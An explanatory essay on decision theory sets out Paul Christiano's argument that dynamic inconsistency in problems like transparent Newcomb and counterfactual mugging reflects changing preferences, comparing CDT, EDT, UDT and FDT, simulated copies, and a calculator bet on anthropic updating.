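# Paul Christiano on dynamic inconsistency and the case for choosing policies

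## The transparent Newcomb problem and the case for choosing a policy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Much of it concerns a single choice at one moment. Harder questions arise when an agent learns something and no longer wants to follow the plan it would have made beforehand. In a 2022 post, *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency*, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works mainly on aligning AI with human interests, asked why this happens. His short answer is that the new information changes what people care about. The post is part of a long discussion, much of it on the website LessWrong, about whether a rational agent should choose acts one by one or choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation.

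Christiano's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two transparent boxes and may take the contents of one or both. The small box always holds $1,000, and the big box holds either $10,000 or nothing. Earlier, a very accurate predictor put $10,000 in the big box if and only if it expected the person to leave the small box alone whatever they saw in the big one. The person looks, finds the big box empty, and must decide whether to take the $1,000.

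Under both leading theories of rational choice, they should take both boxes. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on choosing it. If the big box is empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only the big box yields nothing. If it is full, taking both yields $11,000 and taking only the big box yields $10,000. A follower of CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so no act can now change what the boxes hold.

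A follower of EDT also takes the small box in the transparent problem, but for a different reason. In Newcomb's original problem the big box is opaque, and leaving the small box is evidence that the big one is full. With Christiano's amounts and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, someone who leaves the small box can expect $9,900, and someone who takes it can expect $1,100. So followers of EDT leave it, while followers of CDT take it. When the big box is transparent, the person can already see what it holds, so leaving $1,000 behind gives them no further evidence about it.

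### Four policies and what they earn

The analysis changes if one asks which policy does best. The person can see one of two things and, in each case, either take the small box or leave it, so there are four policies. In the table, p is the chance that the predictor correctly judges whether the person would never take the small box.

| Policy | Big box, if the predictor is perfect | Payoff, if the predictor is perfect | Expected payoff at accuracy p |
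|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the small box | Full | $10,000 | 10,000p |
| Always take it | Empty | $1,000 | 11,000 − 10,000p |
| Take it only if the big box is empty | Empty | $1,000 | 10,000 − 9,000p |
| Take it only if the big box is full | Empty | $0 | 11,000 − 11,000p |

The best alternative to "never" is "always". A person who always takes the small box is sure of $1,000 and gets another $10,000 if the predictor is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. "Never" earns more on average when 10,000p > 11,000 − 10,000p, or p > 0.55, so the predictor can be far from infallible. At 90% accuracy, "never" earns an average of $9,000 and "always" earns $2,000.

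Christiano's rule for filling the big box is stricter than the usual one. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, as in most of the literature, the predictor fills the big box if it expects the person to leave the small one *on seeing the big box full*. Under that rule, a person loses nothing by being disposed to take the $1,000 when the big box is empty. Under Christiano's rule that disposition costs $9,000, so the best policy includes leaving with nothing when the big box is empty. A simpler rule than either of these, and the first that comes to mind, is to fill the big box if the person will in fact leave the small one. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that the predictor can't follow this rule when faced with a contrarian, who takes both boxes if the big one is full and leaves the small one if it is empty. Christiano's predictor can follow its rule with the contrarian,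 who gets $0, as the last row of the table shows.

### Dynamic inconsistency

So a person who could decide in advance would choose never to take the $1,000, but the same person, looking into the box, wants to take it. This is a case of dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent wants its later self to do and what that later self wants to do.

The everyday cases involve impatience. Someone sets an alarm for six because an early start seems worth more than another half hour in bed. At six, the extra half hour is immediate and the benefits of the early start are still some way off, so the person hits snooze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a saver who always plans to put money aside for retirement but, as each payment comes due, prefers one more small indulgence.

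Economists often model such people as hyperbolic discounters, who value a reward roughly in proportion to its size divided by the wait. For them, $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks. If both rewards are delayed by a year, the $200 becomes worth nearly twice as much as the $100, but if both come half a week sooner, the $100 is worth more. Exponential discounting avoids such reversals because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for every week of waiting.

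It doesn't help with the transparent boxes, where the money is there from the start and the agent then learns something. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, abramdemski and JoshuaFox give a test that covers both kinds of case. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, when offered an early chance to commit itself, it would in some situations strictly prefer to commit to something other than what it would do in the moment.

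Followers of CDT and EDT both fail this test on the transparent boxes. Before the prediction, both would make a binding promise to leave the small box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the big one. A follower of EDT could also wear a blindfold, which would return them to the opaque problem, where they leave the small box. With a perfect predictor, the blindfold is worth $9,000 to them. This is an odd result for a theory of rational choice, since economists ordinarily assume that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something for free.

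An agent that foresees such conflicts and can change its own character has a motive to do so. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no wish to change its preferences or its way of deciding. A person is not reflectively stable if, in the evening, they would pay for a pill that would make them value an early start at six the next morning. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski studies a closely related property he calls "tiling", which concerns which features of an agent persist when it can modify itself.

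### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) prevents the conflict from arising. On this view, one should follow the best policy, as judged by the probabilities one held before observing anything. Wei Dai proposed the first version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

To show the contrast with the older theories, let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a an act.

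- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | x, a).
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | x, do(a)), where do(a), an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets the act by hand and alters only what lies causally downstream of it.
- UDT: choose the policy π that maximises E(V | π), then perform the act that π assigns to x.

The expectation in the formula for UDT no longer includes x, so UDT skips updating, which means ruling out the possibilities that conflict with an observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A follower of UDT who sees an empty box still gives a full box its original probability, finds "never" in the first row of the table, and leaves the $1,000.

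An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent draws the balls one by one and, before each draw, must give a probability that the next ball is red, with a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score, over all the orders in which the balls might come out, is to answer each time with the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. An ordinary Bayesian gives the same answers. The two agents act differently only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

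Dai's first version compared single acts, but he later found a fault in it, which is why the current definition mentions policies. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that evaluates only its response to heads may take the $10 because it suspects it would have taken $10 on tails. An agent that evaluates whole policies compares taking $20 either way with the alternatives and takes the $20.

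### Counterfactual mugging

The transparent boxes are not a clean test of updatelessness. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT), set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), an agent should treat its decision as the output of a computation that the predictor has also worked out. In the usual version of the transparent problem, such an agent can update on seeing a full box and still leave the small one, because it imagines that the full box would have been empty if its computation had come out the other way.

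Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case with no such route. Omega, the customary name on LessWrong for a completely honest and reliable predictor, appears and says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Nesov stipulates that the deal happens once, that Omega never comes back, and that the person hears of the game only after the toss, too late to sign a contract with a penalty for refusing.

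Seen from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Seen from after it, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Whatever computation the agent runs, and whoever else has worked out the result, the coin still landed tails. Paying looks good only if one goes on giving heads the weight of one half that it had at the start. Followers of UDT therefore pay, and followers of CDT, EDT and TDT refuse.

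These refusals depend on the assumption that the person gives no weight to the possibility of being a copy inside Omega's simulation. abramdemski and JoshuaFox note that if the person does give it weight, CDT and EDT can lead to the same answer as UDT. They add that a follower of EDT would commit to paying at any time before the result of the toss is revealed. A follower of CDT would commit only before Omega takes the scan on which it bases its prediction, since a later commitment can't affect the prediction.

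Whether a UDT agent pays depends on its prior probabilities, so it does not pay in every story like this one. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet one or the other, and the probability of meeting No-mega is q. Paying Omega is then the better policy only when 4,950(1 − q) is greater than 10,000q, which means q must be below about 0.33.

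### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) was a later attempt to present similar ideas to academic philosophers. It holds that an agent should choose as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. It makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still shows 7,336.

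They apply this to the usual transparent problem, with $1,000,000 in the big box and a predictor that is 99% accurate. An agent who sees a full box considers what would follow if its procedure, given that sight, yielded "take both". The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent imagines a world in which it probably sees an empty box. By this calculation, "take both" is worth about $11,000 and "leave the small box" about $990,000. Like a follower of UDT, the agent leaves the small box and would pay Nesov's mugger.

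The two theories differ in how an agent works out what would follow from a choice. Dai preferred to condition on the choice, much as in EDT, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly present FDT with interventions on a graph, much as in CDT. FDT's supporters disagree about whether it is also updateless by definition. Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation between people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, and people from the funder Open Philanthropy.

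Demski held there that FDT "may or may not be updateless", and that without updatelessness it is basically TDT. Bensinger replied that the name was meant for approaches like UDT, and that it included updatelessness but left open the choice between conditioning and intervening. Scott Garrabrant thought the main claim of the 2017 paper was a separate one, that an agent should identify with its algorithm and not with one physical body. The paper somewhat supports Bensinger's reading. Its agents do not condition on what they see, and the version preferred in a footnote compares policies. When Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked for a case that separates evaluating policies from being updateless, Demski offered counterfactual mugging.

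### The argument from self-modification

The best-known argument for choosing policies starts from the claim that agents following the rival theories would change how they decide if they could. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite its own way of deciding, and learns today that a predictor will examine it tomorrow and then set out the transparent boxes. If it stays as it is, it will take the small box, the predictor will foresee this, and it can expect about $1,100. If it rewrites itself into an agent that never takes the small box, the rewriting will cause a different prediction, and it can expect $9,900. So by the standard of CDT it should rewrite itself, and an agent that follows EDT should do the same by the standard of EDT.

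The agent cannot foresee every such problem, so it does better to adopt a general rule than to make a list of particular promises. The rule is to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the resulting agent "Son of X", where X is the original agent's decision theory. Son of CDT and Son of EDT both follow policies chosen using the beliefs the original agent held when it adopted the rule.

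An agent that wants to bind itself in advance need not bind itself to every act that correlates with good fortune. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a case in which a gene causes both a liking for chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Abstaining is evidence that one lacks the gene, but a follower of CDT has no reason to swear off gum in advance, because the oath would not change the agent's genes, whereas an oath to leave the small box does change what the predictor does. Yudkowsky claims more broadly that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker across a large class of problems.

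Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one should expect the correct decision theory to "endorse its own use". By CDT's own standards, a follower who gets the chance should drop CDT for all future dilemmas, though not for those in which the prediction has already happened. They think such a theory may deserve credit for exposing its own flaws but is a poor candidate for the theory of rational choice. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and the victim of Nesov's mugger has no time for it. An agent that simply follows the best policy needs no contracts or blindfolds, and as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, it never wishes to be a different sort of agent, provided that the problems it meets are fair. A problem is fair in their sense if the outcome depends only on how the agent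 behaves in it, and not on which theory led to the behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results, since followers of FDT nearly always find the big box full, while followers of CDT and EDT nearly always find it empty. For readers who think it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain sight, they offer the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if they will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect a lie 99% of the time. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying, so a traveller who follows CDT or EDT cannot honestly promise to pay and stays in the desert. Many people feel that the rational traveller pays, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this case has exactly the same structure as the transparent boxes.

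*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps these recommendations but attributes them to something like "cooperating with your past self" rather than to decision theory. Some causal decision theorists, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept that their theory makes an agent inconsistent over time and hold that this is rational.

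## Christiano's argument that learning changes what people care about

Christiano accepts that followers of CDT and EDT would, if they could, turn themselves into agents that leave the $1,000, but he doesn't think this exposes a mistake in how they decide later. If the predictor is accurate enough, he finds it unclear what a person facing the empty box should do, but he attributes this to ambiguity about what the person wants. He described this as one of the main changes in his view of decision theory over the preceding few years.

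### The creature whose goals change at midnight

Christiano begins with a creature that pursues its goals rationally all day, but its goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday perhaps something else.

On Monday, the creature knows that at midnight an agent with no interest in art will take its place. It should plan for this, and it would probably stop its goals from changing if it could. This makes the creature dynamically inconsistent and not reflectively stable.

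Yet Tuesday's creature does nothing irrational if it leaves Monday's paintings unfinished. It wants joy, and that goal gives it no reason to return to what it wanted the day before. Christiano holds that sharing the same cells as Monday's creature has no bearing on its decision. He considers it a matter of words whether we call the creature one agent or a different agent each day. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, similarly treats a person's earlier self as another agent with whom the later self might need to coordinate.

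The creatures of different days could still have reasons to help one another. They can't bargain in the ordinary way, because Tuesday's creature can't affect what happened on Monday. But Tuesday's creature might think its choice is correlated with Monday's choice, or with Monday's prediction of what it would do. If Monday's creature predicts well and helps only a successor that will repay it, Tuesday's creature may do best to repay.

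A commenter objected that this reasoning is already updateless, because a follower of EDT in the place of Tuesday's creature would gain nothing by repaying once it knew how much help it had received. Christiano agreed that this cooperation would work only for followers of UDT, or for agents who suspect they exist in someone's imagination. He added that readers with no sympathy for UDT could skip the passage. The same reasons would also apply between two unrelated creatures if one could predict the other.

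### The bell and the two cities

Christiano thinks that he and many other people resemble this creature. He cares a great deal about what will happen to him and much less about other ways the world could have gone. He would treat another possible version of himself roughly as he would treat a different person who was very like him.

Suppose that at 7 AM Christiano thinks there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8 AM. Asked whether the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears silence should stub his toe, he is indifferent. At 8:01, after hearing the bell, he would much prefer that it be the Paul who hears silence. At 7 AM he would reject a deal that spares the Paul who hears the bell one stubbed toe but gives the other Paul two, yet at 8:01 he would welcome the same deal.

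Christiano then changes the example so that both Pauls are real. He does this to address the objection that only Paul's beliefs changed in the original, since he always wanted Paul to be well and at 8 AM found out which Paul was real. In the new version, someone duplicates him at 7 AM and sends the copies to different cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Until 8 AM, neither copy knows which city he is in, and neither cares which of them stubs a toe. Then one hears the bell and starts to favour himself, although he has learned nothing to suggest that the other copy is less real.

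The discussion under Wei Dai's earlier post *Where do selfish values come from?* includes a similar case with numbers. An egoist is duplicated, and one copy must choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other copy. Before the duplication, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, but afterwards the copy takes the one unit for himself.

Christiano uses the moment before the duplication to answer the objection that Paul cared about himself all along and merely didn't know which copy he was. At that moment, Paul knows that there will soon be two of him, and he cares about both. Ignorance of which copy he is can't explain why he cares about both, because there is still only one of him. Once the bell has rung, the Paul who hears it cares about only one.

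A determined opponent can insist that "I only ever cared about me" and that he was unsure which copy he would become. Christiano finds this very unpersuasive because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy is "I". But he considers the remaining disagreement semantic. One can say that Christiano's preferences change, or that they stay fixed on "the real me" while the meaning of that phrase changes. Either way, he accepts a deal at 8:01 that he rejects at 7 AM.

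Dai's post had already described an agent of this kind, as one of three possible designs for a selfish agent. It starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Dai notes that such an agent refuses to pay Nesov's counterfactual mugger. In another design, the agent values only its own perceptions. In the remaining one, the agent always cares about whoever fits a detailed description of itself. Dai thinks human selfishness can't begin this way, since nobody is born with such a description in their brain.

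Christiano presents the narrowing of his concern as a fact about himself, not a principle of rationality. Other minds could care about all creatures equally, or about every nearby copy of themselves.

### Altruists and worlds that did not happen

Money that someone plans to give away differs from a stubbed toe, which hurts only the person who stubs it. In the two-city case, Christiano would pay $1 so that his copy could receive $2, and he would be as willing to do so after the bell as before it, because the copy can do as much good with the money as he can and he doesn't care which of them does it.

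When there is one city and one Paul, the altruist's preferences are less clear. Once the bell has rung, a dollar sent to the silent world could help only people in a world that did not happen. Some people feel they should still care about those people, and others do not. Christiano observes that for many people it matters why the bell rang. If it rang by chance, there may be distant planets or other branches of reality where someone just like him hears silence. If the bell was wired to ring when some remote digit of pi is odd, there is no such place, because the silent world was never possible and he just hadn't calculated the digit.

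Christiano expects discussion to settle some of these disagreements. But he thinks everyone should be able to imagine a mind that keeps caring about people in worlds that might have been, and another that does not. Both can be fully informed and reason well, so rationality alone doesn't determine which attitude to have. He thinks most people are at least somewhat inclined to care only about the people in this world.

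Concern can also survive in part, and in Nesov's problem a small remnant is enough to change the decision. Suppose that someone who has seen the coin land tails keeps a fraction h of their original concern for what happens on heads. The value they put on paying is

0.5 × h × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000h − $50,

so they should pay if h is above 0.01. With h = 1 the formula gives $4,950, the value of paying as seen before the toss. With h = 0 the person refuses, just as someone who updates would, even though they have given the two sides of the coin the same probabilities throughout. This is the sense in which Christiano thinks that apparent differences between EDT and UDT are better explained as differences in preferences.

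### The empty big box

Suppose someone sees through the transparent boxes that the big one is empty. They care only about their own future experiences and would spend any money on themselves. In every future they could now experience, they leave with either $1,000 or nothing, never $10,000. Christiano thinks this person has a pretty good case for taking the $1,000.

Before looking, the same person would have committed to leaving it. Christiano says their situation has exactly the same structure as the midnight creature's. At first they cared about all the possible versions of themselves, in proportion to how likely each was. When they see the empty box, they stop caring about the versions who saw a full one. The versions are now in conflict, which is "a great tragedy" to the person who had not yet looked. Unlike the creature, the person can prevent the change by closing their eyes, because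 it comes from new information and not the passage of time.

A commenter pointed out a slip in this description. If the version who sees an empty box leaves the $1,000, the versions who see a full box become more likely to exist, but they are no better off. So the concern that disappears must include concern about which versions exist. With a perfect predictor, someone who keeps a fraction h of that concern compares $10,000h with $1,000, and should leave the $1,000 if h is above 0.1.

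### Choosing inside a simulation

The conflict is starkest if the predictor works by running detailed simulations of the person. There are then three copies of the person. Two are inside the predictor, where one sees the big box empty and the other sees it full. The third is outside and sees whatever the predictor has arranged. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, that copies who see the same thing act alike, and that anyone who sees the big box full leaves the small box. The table shows the result of each choice open to someone who sees the big box empty.

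| | Take the small box | Leave the small box |
|---|---|---|
| What the real person sees | An empty big box | A full big box |
| Chance that the chooser is the real person | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chooser's own expected gain | $500 | $0 |
| Real person's gain | $1,000 | $10,000 |

If the chooser takes the small box, the predictor leaves the big box empty. A simulated person and the real person then both see an empty big box, and the chooser could be either of them. If the chooser leaves the small box, the real person sees a full big box, so anyone who sees an empty one must be inside the simulation.

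Someone who cares only about their own experience would prefer an even chance of $1,000 to a certainty of nothing. Christiano says that explaining the whole arrangement to the simulated person would not change this, because leaving the small box could only benefit a different human, whom they no longer care about. But someone who wants money to improve the world would rather the real person had $10,000 than $1,000, so they are happy to walk away with nothing.

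One commenter called the 50% figure wrong, arguing that anyone who sees an empty box and refuses the $1,000 must be in the simulation and so loses nothing by refusing. The commenter concluded that one should always leave the small box, even if one cares "only about the real world". The observation about refusing is correct, but it doesn't conflict with the 50% figure, which applies to someone who takes the box. The conclusion holds for someone who cares how the real person fares, but not for someone who cares only about their own experience, because refusing gives up an even chance of being real and $1,000 richer.

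The commenter makes a better point about the full box. A perfect predictor never fills the big box for someone who would then take both, so anyone who sees it full and takes both is in the simulation and gains nothing. Even a selfish person therefore does at least as well by leaving the small box when the big one is full. Doing so is enough to win the larger prize under the usual rule for filling the big box, but not under Christiano's stricter rule.

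The chance of being in the simulation depends on how the predictor works. In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Drescher (2022) compared predictors that run different numbers of simulations. If the predictor always runs two, one with a full box and one with an empty box, Drescher puts the chance of being in one of them at two thirds. That fits a person who hasn't looked yet and could be the real person or either simulated copy. Someone who sees an empty box can't be the copy who sees a full one, so if the real box is also empty, the chance is even, as Christiano has it. If the predictor instead runs only one simulation, with a full box, anyone who sees an empty box knows that they are real.

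Drescher argues that followers of CDT and EDT will leave the small box once they accept that they might be simulated, even if they think it improbable. In his version the big box can hold $1,000,000, so a simulated person may be able to multiply the final payoff by a thousand. Suppose the real person would take the $1,000 if the big box were empty. A simulated chooser who leaves the small box then makes the real person $999,000 richer, while a real chooser who leaves it loses $1,000. Leaving it is worthwhile if the chance of being simulated is above one in a thousand, or one in ten with Christiano's amounts. But this calculation counts the real person's money as a benefit to the simulated one. The selfish person in Christiano's example doesn't count it, however likely they think it is that they are simulated.

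People who do care about the real person must also guess what the simulation is for. Another commenter imagined a reversed problem where the predictor fills the big box if and only if it expects the person to take the $1,000 in the ordinary problem. If the predictor is running the simulation for that purpose, leaving the small box deprives the real person of $10,000. If both purposes were equally likely, the reasons for and against leaving it would roughly cancel out. The altruist's argument therefore depends on a prior about how the simulation affects the real world, much as the argument for paying Nesov's mugger depends on No-mega being improbable. The description of the problem favours the ordinary purpose, but someone who suspects they are inside a simulation may wonder how far to trust it.

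One could extend the idea of being simulated by saying that, whenever a person's response to seeing something would affect what happens in cases where it isn't real, a version of the person inside that hypothetical is seeing it. Nobody could then be sure that what they saw was real, so nobody could ever really update on it, and CDT, EDT and UDT would all recommend the same acts. Christiano says his post will probably not interest people who accept this and have no indexical preferences, which are preferences that depend on which person, copy or possible version one is.

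Christiano takes roughly a middle position. He thinks explicitly about how much he cares about worlds he "knows" don't exist, but he justifies that concern largely by his deep uncertainty about whether those worlds are the unreal ones or his own world exists only in the thoughts of someone in a real one.

### Christiano's conclusions

Christiano no longer finds updating very plausible as a fundamental principle of decision theory, and he doesn't think reflective stability is much of an argument for leaving the small box in the transparent problem.

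They fit together because both follow from treating the narrowing of concern as a change in preferences. A person may ignore possibilities that their observations have ruled out because they no longer care what happens in them, which explains the behavior without a separate rule of updating. If the person's preferences have changed, their earlier wish to be bound is like the wish of Monday's creature. Christiano denies that such a wish gives the later self a further reason to help the earlier one. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that followers of CDT would rewrite themselves if they could, because a selfish person following any theory of choice would want to stop their concern from narrowing.

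Christiano believes that his altruistic preferences are roughly stable in this sense and that his indexical ones are not. This suggests that he would have reason to leave $1,000 he meant to give away, and a good case for taking $1,000 he meant to spend on himself. He is tentatively comfortable using UDT and finds the alternatives unappealing, though he expects he is still wrong about big parts of decision theory.

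Christiano's claim covers most of the behaviour he calls updateless, but not everything that people call learning. One commenter noted that people also learn how to be more effective agents, which doesn't look like a change in preferences. That kind of learning doesn't undermine the argument, because UDT allows for it just as it allows for the changing forecasts in Dai's urn example.

Christiano gave a different account of the dispute in an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He thought everyone was fairly uncertain about the choice between causal and evidential reasoning, but that the disagreement about updatelessness was largely semantic. He said most causal decision theorists would agree that, if they could, they should stop doing what their theory calls right and become the kind of person one would want to be. They also wouldn't recommend building an AI that uses causal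 decision theory, because it would have bad consequences. On this account, the two camps differ over which questions are interesting and how to use words such as "right".

He did mention one possible disagreement about facts. Parfit's hitchhiker, standing at a cash machine in town, might suspect that they exist only in the head of someone reasoning about them, and that would make it easier to pay. In the 2022 post he develops this thought into the simulated chooser, but he also describes a difference in what people care about. Two people could agree about the predictor, the simulations and the meaning of "right", and still act differently in front of the empty box because only one of them cares what happens to anyone else.

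## Whether updating belongs in the theory of choice

Christiano had doubts about updating before the 2022 post. In *EDT vs CDT*, Christiano (2018) gave a basic argument for EDT and answered common objections. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, he took up an argument for CDT that he had left out, that followers of EDT may have to condition on something impossible. In a later post, *EDT with updating double counts*, he concluded that a follower of EDT should use the probabilities they held before observing anything.

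### The calculator bet

Someone gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 50%, then checks it on a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. The calculator shows "true". A bet on X wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. On ordinary reasoning, X is now 99% likely and the bet is a terrible one, worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

Christiano shows that a follower of EDT will accept it under four assumptions:

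- The person has impartial values. They want their copies to have as much money as possible in total and don't mind which copy has it.
- The universe is so big that many copies of the person face exactly this decision.
- The person treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about anything else.
- The person first updates on what they have seen, then picks the act with the best expected outcome.

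Suppose N copies check X. Since X is a mathematical statement, it is true for all of them or false for all of them. If it is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and if it is false, 0.01N do. Those who see "true" all reason alike, so if one accepts the bet, they all do. Together they win $0.99N if X is true and lose $1,000 × 0.01N = $10N if it is false. With updated probabilities, accepting is worth

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ +$0.88N,

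so the person accepts. With the prior probabilities it is worth

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N,

so the person refuses. On average half the copies see "true", which makes the loss $9.01 for each copy that bets, just as in the ordinary calculation.

If the possible loss is L instead of $1,000, the person who updates accepts the bet whenever 0.99 × 0.99 is greater than 0.01 × 0.01 × L, so for any L below $9,801. Someone who would risk that much to win $1 is betting as if X were 99.99% likely. With prior probabilities, the limit on L is $99, which corresponds to 99%.

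Christiano thinks the person uses the calculator's answer twice, once to raise their belief in X and once to determine how many copies are betting alongside them if X is true. Each use multiplies the odds by 99. He thinks the second use is inherent in EDT, because someone who cares about all their copies, and whose choice is correlated with the copies' choices, has to add up what happens to all of them. He therefore gives up the first use, which is updating on the answer.

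The person still bets at 99%, so this is less drastic than it sounds. Christiano holds that the usual arguments for updating only constrain how one should bet. Some are based on counting the observers who would see what one has seen. Others are Dutch book arguments, which show that a person with the wrong odds will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. If "belief" means the odds at which one would bet, then for a follower of EDT, beliefs are outputs of the calculation rather than inputs to it.

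In the interview with Wiblin, Christiano had treated updatelessness and the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as separate questions. In this post he says that whether to be updateless "isn't really a free parameter in EDT". He attributes the remaining difference over the transparent boxes to values or identity, the idea he developed in 2022.

### Is it a mistake to accept?

Some readers think the person should take the bet. One commenter argued that the number of copies who bet is a real effect of the decision. If X is true, the copies who would have lost money are those who saw "false", and they aren't betting. The commenter compared this with a case where every copy bets on what its own calculator shows. In that case, 99% win and 1% lose whether or not X is true, and nobody should bet.

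*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* returned to the problem in 2026, and a commenter replied with a different comparison. Suppose only one person checks the calculator, and a machine makes N clones of that person with probability 99% if the calculator's answer is right and 1% if it is wrong. Seeing "true" is then evidence both that X is true and that there are many clones, so odds of about 9,801 to 1 seem right. The commenter saw no relevant difference from Christiano's case.

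The two cases differ in their average result, calculated before anyone looks. A policy of accepting the $1,000 bet on seeing "true" gains about $0.44N with the cloning machine and loses about $4.5N in Christiano's case. The cloning story has two chance events with odds of 99 to 1, and the calculator bet has one. To someone who has already updated, the two cases look the same. So the dispute is about whether seeing "true" is evidence for X in a universe so big that some copies see "true" whatever the answer is.

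Another commenter suggested a more limited kind of updating, in which an agent rules out only the worlds where nobody sees what the agent has seen. In a large world with enough randomness, this rules out nothing, so an agent who follows EDT is updateless by default and refuses the bet. In a small or predictable world, it can rule out some possibilities, and an agent who sees an empty box may then stop caring about versions of themselves who see a full one.

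Christiano replied that it isn't clear in what sense a person doesn't exist in a world that contains something perfectly correlated with them. He would rule out only the worlds where the decision has no effect. Ruling them out never changes a choice, because they add the same amount to the value of every option. He still thought it unclear whether a selfish person should be updateless in front of the transparent boxes.

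The other commenter then proposed a grid based on two questions: whether you would help a recent copy of yourself who has had one experience you haven't, and whether you would help a version of yourself who seems not to exist.

| | Would help a version that seems not to exist | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Would help a copy with one different experience** | Clearly reasonable | Cares only about copies that "exist", perhaps from confusion about existence |
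| **Would not** | Cares only about versions with some special connection to oneself, perhaps from confusion about personal identity | Possibly sensible for a selfish person |

The commenter thought it might be possible to rule out the two mixed positions. In 2022 Christiano was more tolerant of the top-right one, which would allow even an unselfish person to take the $1,000 when the box beside it is empty.

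### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends two rules for updating on one's own place in the world. The first, the self-indication assumption, weights each world's probability by the number of observers in it who see what one sees. The second weights it by the fraction of observers in that world who do. Both rules give X a probability of 99% after the calculator shows "true".

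DiGiovanni points out that the double count depends on impartial values. The table shows the most that different followers of EDT would risk to win $1.

| Whose money counts | Probabilities | Most they would risk | Equivalent belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy's | Updated | $9,801 | 99.99% |
| Every copy's | Prior | $99 | 99% |
| Only their own | Updated | $99 | 99% |
| Only their own | Prior | $1 | 50% |

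A selfish person who updates on the calculator's answer bets sensibly, but one who keeps the prior, and counts their own money once whether X is true or false, ignores the calculator. CDT followers are in the same position, even if they are altruists, because their bet doesn't cause anyone else to bet. A commenter on Christiano's post accepts this, and says that the argument counts against updating in every non-causal theory but that CDT needs updating to handle everyday cases.

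DiGiovanni finds it "bizarrely ad hoc" that how far a person updates should depend on their decision theory, or on how much they care about others. Someone undecided between CDT and EDT would have to adjust their beliefs about the world to match their decision theory. Christiano's answer is that a selfish person will also bet at 99% if they care about possible versions of themselves in proportion to their probability and, after looking, only about those who saw "true". This gives the same betting odds as updating, but DiGiovanni's complaint is about beliefs. He thinks an agent starts from beliefs, which should be judged by their own principles, whereas Christiano treats beliefs as a summary of how the agent would bet.

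Christiano allows some principles to constrain the probabilities used in EDT, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. DiGiovanni sees no principled reason to use simplicity to decide between priors but not use similar considerations to decide between rules for updating. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), he argues more generally that a strong feeling about which choice is right can help us find reasons but is not itself a reason. He imagines a friend who feels sure they should play a casino game and therefore decides that the winning outcomes are probable. Christiano begins from the feeling that 99% is "clearly" right, but his case also rests on the same evidence appearing in two places in the sum.

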